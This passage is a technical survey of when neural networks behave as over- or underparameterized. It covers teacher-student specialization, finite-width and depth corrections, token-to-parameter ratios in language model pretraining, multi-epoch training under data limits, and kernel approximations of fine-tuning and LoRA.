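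This weakness may be specific to fully connected networks. Barbier and colleagues cite work in which convolutional networks learn more informative features at the same ratio of data to width.

### Data in proportion to the number of parameters

More data per parameter makes stronger feature learning possible. Barbier and colleagues study this in their near-interpolation scaling, where m is of order a and n is of order a². Their theory covers both the mild regime and networks with fewer parameters than training points.

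The labels come from a random teacher with the same architecture as the student, plus some noise. The student is Bayes-optimal. It uses the teacher's architecture, weight distribution and noise level, and averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by their probability given the data. No other method can have a lower average squared error. The theory therefore describes the best possible result of training, and Barbier and colleagues make no theoretical claims about how learning proceeds.

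A count of coefficients explains what the student can learn. We can split the teacher's function into a linear part, a quadratic part and parts of higher degree. For a = 150 and m = 75, these have the following sizes:

| Part of the target | Number of coefficients |
|---|---|
| Linear | 150 |
| Quadratic | 11,325 |
| Cubic | 573,800 |
| All weights of the teacher | 11,325 |

A dataset with a² = 22,500 examples determines the linear part and gives substantial information about the quadratic part, but it is far too small to determine the cubic coefficients individually. However, the same 11,325 teacher weights determine the coefficients of every degree, so a student that recovers those weights also learns the cubic and higher parts without additional examples.

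The theory predicts two phases as n/a² increases. With little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation of the target, and the rest of the target acts as noise. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal because the error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. Beyond a critical amount of data, individual student neurons start to align with individual teacher neurons, and this specialization lowers the error further.

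Teacher neurons with larger output weights affect the labels more, so the student learns them first. If all the output weights are equal, the neurons specialize together. If the weights take two sizes, there are two specialization transitions. Gaussian output weights give a continuous sequence of transitions. For tanh, which has no quadratic part, the error stays flat until specialization begins and then drops suddenly. With two hidden layers, the first layer needs less data to specialize than the second.

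Specialization cannot happen with the activation σ(z) = z² and Gaussian teacher weights, because many different sets of neurons give the same matrix Σ w_i w_iᵀ and therefore the same function.

With a = 150 and m = 75, Barbier and colleagues compared the Bayesian network with a random feature model that had 33,750 frozen neurons. The random feature model trains one output weight per neuron, so it has about three times as many trainable weights as the Bayesian network has parameters, and they chose its regularization by cross-validation. The Bayesian network still had lower test error, for both ReLU and tanh. But they started its sampling algorithm close to the teacher's weights, which nobody has in practice, so the comparison shows that good features help but doesn't show that training can find them.

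The formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them. They closely match the simulations, including some that use downsized MNIST images labeled by a random teacher, though the match on MNIST is worse when data is scarce.

### Where training gets stuck

Barbier and colleagues tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples networks according to their probability given the data, and the optimizer Adam. From random starts, both algorithms quickly found the universal solution and then stopped improving. When the teacher's output weights took only a few values, the time to leave this plateau grew exponentially with the input dimension. For Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive.

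For ReLU networks of the teacher's width, Adam's error plateaued at twice that of the universal solution. The factor of two follows if Adam behaves like a sampler. On any input, the teacher's output is then f̄ + u and a sampled network's is f̄ + u′, where f̄ is the optimal average prediction and the deviations u and u′ are independent with the same variance V. The average prediction has error V, a single sampled network has error 2V, and the average of s sampled networks has error V(1 + 1/s).

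Wider students behaved as if they contained several samples. When the teacher had 100 neurons, a student with 500 reached roughly the same error as an average of five networks, which is 1.2V. Extra width brought the error closer to that of the universal solution, but did not make the students specialize in a reasonable time.

These training experiments used m = a/2 and between 2.5a² and 5a² examples, which is five to ten examples per parameter for a student of the teacher's width. This puts them outside the mild regime, so they do not test whether a network with slightly more parameters than examples gets stuck in the same way.

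Lauditi and colleagues follow gradient descent in a joint limit, but only for deep linear networks. In this limit, input dimension, width and the number of training examples n grow in proportion. They find that under μP, the scaling designed to keep features changing at every width, the largest singular values of the weights grow at similar rates in narrow and wide networks. Under the scaling that leads to a fixed kernel, the rates depend strongly on width.

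### Corrections at finite width

If a network's width is much larger than its number of training examples, we can treat the network as an infinitely wide one plus a small correction. In the kernel limit, its predictions vary around their infinite-width values with a variance of order 1/m, so for a smooth loss, the average test loss differs from its limit by order 1/m. The extra error of the wide students in the previous experiment, V/s, also shrinks in inverse proportion to their width.

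Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, tested the 1/m prediction by training deep networks on roughly 100 examples, at widths far above that number. The gap between the loss and its infinite-width value fell as 1/m across several architectures, datasets and loss functions. They call this behaviour variance-limited. Similarly, when n is much larger than p, the gap between the loss and its infinite-data value is of order 1/n.

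In the resolution-limited regime, the loss instead depends on how finely the network can resolve the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and the network is large enough to fit them all. A new input is then at a distance of order n^(−1/d) from its nearest training point. If the network is a good piecewise linear approximation to the target, its error scales as the square of this distance, so the squared loss is of order n^(−4/d). Halving the loss takes four times as much data when d = 8 and sixteen times as much when d = 16. When data is plentiful and the network is small, the same scaling holds with p in place of n.

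| What grows | Relative size | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Width m | m much larger than n | Gap to the infinite-width loss falls as 1/m |
| Training points n | n much larger than p | Gap to the infinite-data loss falls as 1/n |
| Training points n | p much larger than n | Loss falls as a power of n set by d |
| Parameters p | n much larger than p | Loss falls as a power of p set by d |

In experiments with teacher networks, where Bahri and colleagues could choose d, the exponents closely matched 4/d, but the relationship was less clear for standard image datasets. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to practice. A theory that takes m to infinity at fixed n cannot cover the case in that regime's last row, where model size limits performance. Simon and colleagues think that joint limits are probably necessary to explain scaling laws when data grows in proportion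 to parameters, as it usually does for language models. They add that no theory yet reliably predicts the exponents for realistic data and architectures.

Corrections in powers of 1/m also become unreliable as n approaches m. In the Gaussian example, the eigenvalues differ from 1 by up to about 2√(n/m), which is small for 100 points and 100,000 neurons but not when there are as many points as neurons.

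Depth matters in a similar way. In a random ReLU network with the variance-preserving initialization, each hidden layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. The factors are independent, so after k layers of width m their product has variance

(1 + 5/m)^k − 1 ≈ e^(5k/m) − 1.

This is 0.63 for ten layers of width 100 and 0.65 for a hundred layers of width 1,000. The two values are close because k/m is the same in both cases. For a hundred layers of width 100 it is about 130, which means that the signal nearly dies out in most random networks but becomes very large in a few.

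Residual networks avoid this growth if each layer's contribution shrinks as depth increases. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to scale the contributions. Dividing each one by the depth gives a limit in which the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer, and dividing by the square root of the depth gives a limit in which it moves like a random walk. The two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic transformers, and it is unclear which is more relevant.

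### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, by analogy with solving a differential equation on a grid, where a finer grid takes more computation but gives a smaller error. Width and depth correspond to the grid, and perhaps the learning rate, batch size and dataset size do too. The hypothesis implies that finite size typically makes a network perform worse and is worthwhile only because it saves data, time, memory and computation.

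Nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it, but Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that cannot be achieved in any other way would refute it. The finite convolutional networks that outperformed their fixed kernels do not refute it, because an infinite network with a different scaling can also learn features. Adlam and Pennington's example, in which an intermediate width did best, comes closer. But it concerns one kind of kernel regression with very noisy labels, and a stronger penalty on the weights might help an infinitely wide network just as much.

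The words "in any other way" make the hypothesis hard to refute. An experimenter would have to compare the finite network with infinite ones under every reasonable choice of scaling, regularization and training time, and someone could always propose another choice. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified which infinite model a given network approximates and how quickly the difference between them should shrink.

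## Which regime networks in use belong to

Cooper wrote in 2020 that modern networks are "essentially always overparameterized", meaning that p exceeds n. This still holds for image classifiers on the standard benchmarks, but not for language models, which are usually pretrained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning, however, which continues training a finished model on a much smaller dataset, can use fewer examples than a layer has neurons.

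| Network | Training points n | Outputs b | Width m | Parameters p | p/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 10 | 512 | 1.74 million | 35 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.28 million images | 1,000 | 2,048 | 25.6 million | 20 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 trillion tokens | about 100,000 | 4,096 | 7 billion | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion tokens | about 152,000 | 4,096 | 8.2 billion | 0.0002 |

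The first network is one that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels. For ResNet-50, a standard residual network, m is the number of features that enter the output layer. For the language models, m is the length of the vector that represents each token between layers, and b is the size of the vocabulary. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives the width and training data of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives the parameter and token counts for Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba released in 2025.

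### Counting images and counting equations

Both image classifiers fit Cooper's mild regime well. The square root of n is 224 for CIFAR-10 and 1,132 for ImageNet, and each network is about twice that wide.

Because ResNet-50 has 1,000 outputs, fitting ImageNet exactly means solving 1,281,167,000 equations, about 50 for each parameter. Cooper's formula for the dimension of the set of perfect fits, p − bn, gives about −1.26 billion. Almost every list of real-valued targets therefore has no perfect fit, and the manifold theorem describes an empty set. The CIFAR-10 network has 3.5 parameters per equation, so its count doesn't rule out perfect fits.

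Classifying every image correctly requires less than solving every equation, so neither count determines whether ResNet-50 can memorize its training labels. A label drawn from 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits, and all the labels together about 12.8 million bits, or half a bit per parameter. Trained networks stored more than that per parameter in the memorization experiments. This agrees with the ImageNet experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which an Inception network fitted most of its random labels.

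Convolutional layers also make "width" ambiguous. The first layer of VGG, an older image classifier, has 64 channels, each computed at 224 × 224 positions. That is 3.2 million neurons, more than the number of ImageNet images, but they share only 1,792 parameters. The layer meets the very wide condition if width is counted in neurons, but p is far below n². The theorems about one wide early layer don't apply either, because they assume the later layers are fully connected.

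These counts also don't determine which theory describes a network's training. Lauditi and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the singular values at 256 channels evolved much like those at 2,048, as infinite-width theory predicts. Both widths are far below 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

### Is a token a training point?

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so every position in the text supplies an input and a label. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as an average over all positions in all training sequences. If each position counts as one training example, n is the number of tokens.

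We could instead count each sequence as one training point. If we cut OLMo 2's 4 trillion tokens into sequences of 4,096, n falls to about 980 million, and the model has seven parameters per training point. But the model must now make 4,096 predictions for each sequence, so b rises by the same factor that n falls, and the number of equations, bn, stays the same.

Tokens in real text are not independent, so a trillion of them constrain a model less than a trillion unrelated examples would. Some constraints also contradict one another. For example, all documents start from the same empty context but not all with the same word, so no model of any size can predict every first token with certainty.

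OLMo 2 7B lacks the capacity to fit its training data exactly. At the 3.5 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about 0.006 bits per training token. Theorems about reaching zero training loss therefore have little bearing on this kind of pretraining.

### From 20 tokens per parameter to thousands

The largest language models already did not fit Cooper's description in 2020. GPT-3, published that year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters then rose because of a calculation about training compute.

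Training a model with p parameters on n tokens takes about 6pn arithmetic operations. A common formula for the resulting loss, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, use as their starting point, is

L = E + A/p^α + B/n^β,

where E is the unavoidable uncertainty of language and the other two terms are the costs of a small model and of limited data. Minimizing L with the product pn held fixed gives

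αA/p^α = βB/n^β.

If the exponents are equal, the best ratio n/p is the same for every budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute with about one token per parameter.

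Barbier and colleagues cite this proportional growth as a reason to place large language models near interpolation. The growth rate matches Cooper's mild regime, where p is of order n. But a model trained at the Chinchilla ratio has fewer parameters than training tokens, so it is mildly *under*parameterized.

Developers have since moved to much higher ratios. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models for longer because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Qwen3 8B exceeds even that, with about 4,400.

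### Many passes over limited text

Text may run short, however. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while pretraining compute quadruples. Most pretraining still makes a single pass over its data, but developers can repeat text when they run out. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that repeating text for up to four passes is almost as good as using new text, after which the gains shrink quickly.

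Several groups have simulated a shortage by limiting the text and letting the model grow. Their larger models have more parameters than tokens.

| Experiment | Distinct tokens | Parameters | Parameters per token | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 7 | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 million | 1.4 billion | 14 | Tuned for each model |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 500 million | 2.2 billion | 4.4 | 3 |
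| Min | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 32 |

Overfitting becomes the main problem at these ratios. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with a standard weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher loss on new text than the 600-million-parameter model, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of passes. When they also tuned weight decay, using 3.2 for the two largest models, the loss fell with every increase in model size. A penalty on the weights likewise suppresses the double-descent peak in linear regression.

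Lovelace and colleagues found that parameters per token predict the damage. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and added a penalty to the usual formula. Its simplest version is

P · R · p/n,

where n counts distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes and P is a fitted constant. More flexible versions fit better and grow faster than in proportion to p/n. Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 percent.

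This penalty also grows with each extra pass over the data, so a larger model can still do better at a fixed compute budget, because it makes fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained two models on 500 million tokens. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes for one, and the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes for the other. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.73 on new text, compared with 20.44 for the smaller one.

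The number of passes that help also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, used smaller batches than usual, cut the documents into new sequences on every pass and applied weight decay to the token embeddings. With this recipe, the best number of passes over a billion tokens was 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 240 for one with 153 million. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found the same dependence on size in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. Larger models overfitted earlier, although one with a billion parameters was still improving after 480 passes over a billion tokens.

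The Chinchilla formula is also inaccurate here because it adds separate terms for p and n. It therefore predicts that a shortage of data raises every model's loss by the same amount. Xu and colleagues found that the increase is greater for larger models.

These experiments restore Cooper's condition p > n, but they aren't designed to reach interpolation. Strong weight decay works against an exact fit, and the researchers choose the number of passes that gives the lowest loss on held-out text. In Min's runs with very small batches, the training loss kept falling after the loss on new text stopped improving.

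Even the largest models need not be overparameterized. Min considers a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens, or 143 tokens per parameter. It would need more than 10 trillion parameters to have more parameters than tokens. Min extrapolates that even the 70-billion-parameter model could take over 20 years to reach its best stopping point with small batches.

### Fine-tuning with fewer examples than neurons

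Fine-tuning datasets can be small enough to meet the very wide condition. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model of width m = 768, on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. The tasks have two to six labels, so the number of training examples n is between 32 and 384, and m is 2 to 24 times n.

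The last-layer argument for very wide networks applies directly to pretrained models, because it doesn't require random initialization. A researcher only has to check that the model's final features for the n examples are linearly independent.

Malladi and colleagues asked whether training all the layers is nearly linear too. They computed the kernel at the pretrained weights and compared kernel regression with ordinary fine-tuning on five random training sets per task. They counted a task as showing kernel behaviour if it passed three tests:

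- Kernel regression reaches at least 90 percent of the performance of fine-tuning.
- The linearized model achieves at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning brings.
- The average relative change in the kernel's entries is below 2.

Kernel regression consistently passed the first test on 12 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently passed all three. With 16 examples per label, SGD fine-tuning reached 89.0 percent accuracy on one movie-review task, and kernel regression reached 88.3 percent. On a task that sorts questions by type, fine-tuning reached 80.3 percent and kernel regression 56.0 percent.

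The third test is lenient because it allows an average entry to change by almost twice its original size. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying measurements.

The wording of the task also mattered. The kernel did best when a prompt turned classification into filling in a blank, such as "It was [great/terrible]" after a review. Without a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. A theorem by Malladi and colleagues suggests why. Fine-tuning becomes linear in the infinite-width limit if the pretrained model's error on the task vanishes as the width grows and the network meets some further conditions. Chizat and colleagues' measure of laziness is also proportional to the initial error, so a model that can almost do the task already needs to change little during fine-tuning.

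### A kernel that changes size but not direction

Later work mostly supports a weaker claim than a constant kernel. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break training into single steps. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents their formula, one step of size η on an example x changes the log-probabilities that the model assigns on another input x′ by approximately

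−η A(x′) K_t(x′, x) G(x).

Here G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores on x, K_t is the kernel at step t, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The formula holds for any sufficiently small step, even if the kernel changes during training. Predicting many steps from the first kernel requires the kernel to stay somewhat stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland confirmed a relaxed form of this stability, in which one example's relative influence on others stays roughly the same.

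*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly found that the kernel of a language model changes during fine-tuning while its direction remains stable. A stable direction can be enough for a constant kernel to describe the path of the predictions. Suppose that K_t = c(t)K_0 for some positive function c. Under the squared loss, the predictions then follow df/dt = −c(t)K_0r. In a new time variable τ with dτ/dt = c(t), this becomes df/dτ = −K_0r, the equation for the constant kernel K_0, so the predictions take the same path at a different speed.

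Part of the explanation may be that most of the kernel's change has already happened during pretraining. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* that the kernel changes substantially early in training and then keeps changing only within a narrow cone of directions. This limited change still matters, since the networks performed significantly better than fully linearized ones.

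Near-linearity can be imposed when it doesn't arise on its own. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖², where θ_0 is the vector of pretrained weights. Under the squared loss and a smoothness condition, the weights then move at most a constant times ‖r(0)‖/λ, however long training lasts. But too large a λ hurts task performance, and the paper's bound on the gap between the network and its linearization still grows in proportion to training time.

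### Obstacles to applying the theorems

Most convergence proofs use the independence of random initial weights to show that the kernel is invertible, but pretraining removes that independence. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel remains stable during fine-tuning from pretrained weights, for a class of sufficiently wide networks that includes transformer decoders. But a stable kernel can still have eigenvalues so small that training never fits part of the data.

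Transformers also contain attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Most of the theorems don't cover these layers. Wang's 2026 theorem covers some transformers if a feedforward block near the output has more than nb hidden neurons, where n is the number of training examples and b is the number of outputs. RoBERTa-base has 3,072 in each block, enough for 1,535 examples with two outputs. Qwen3 8B has 12,288 in each block, too few for even one prediction if the task is to predict the next token from a vocabulary of 152,000.

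Comparing width with the number of examples fails for models that learn to write answers, because each token is a separate prediction. A set of 2,000 answers with 200 tokens each has fewer examples than Qwen3 8B has neurons per layer, but it contains 400,000 predictions, about 100 times the model's width. The output layer alone can therefore no longer fit arbitrary targets.

Much fine-tuning trains only a few parameters. A LoRA adapter adds the product BA of two thin trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trained parameters instead of 16.8 million. The rank of the kernel matrix cannot exceed the number of trained parameters, so with a small adapter the kernel matrix can be singular even in a very wide model.

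Malladi and colleagues show that the restriction does little harm if the rank is high enough, because the adapter then has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. B starts random and A starts at zero, so the gradient with respect to A is a random projection of the gradient with respect to the full matrix. The kernel consists of inner products of gradients, which random projections approximately preserve if their dimension is high enough. This result explains how LoRA trains on tasks where full fine-tuning is itself nearly linear, but not on other tasks.
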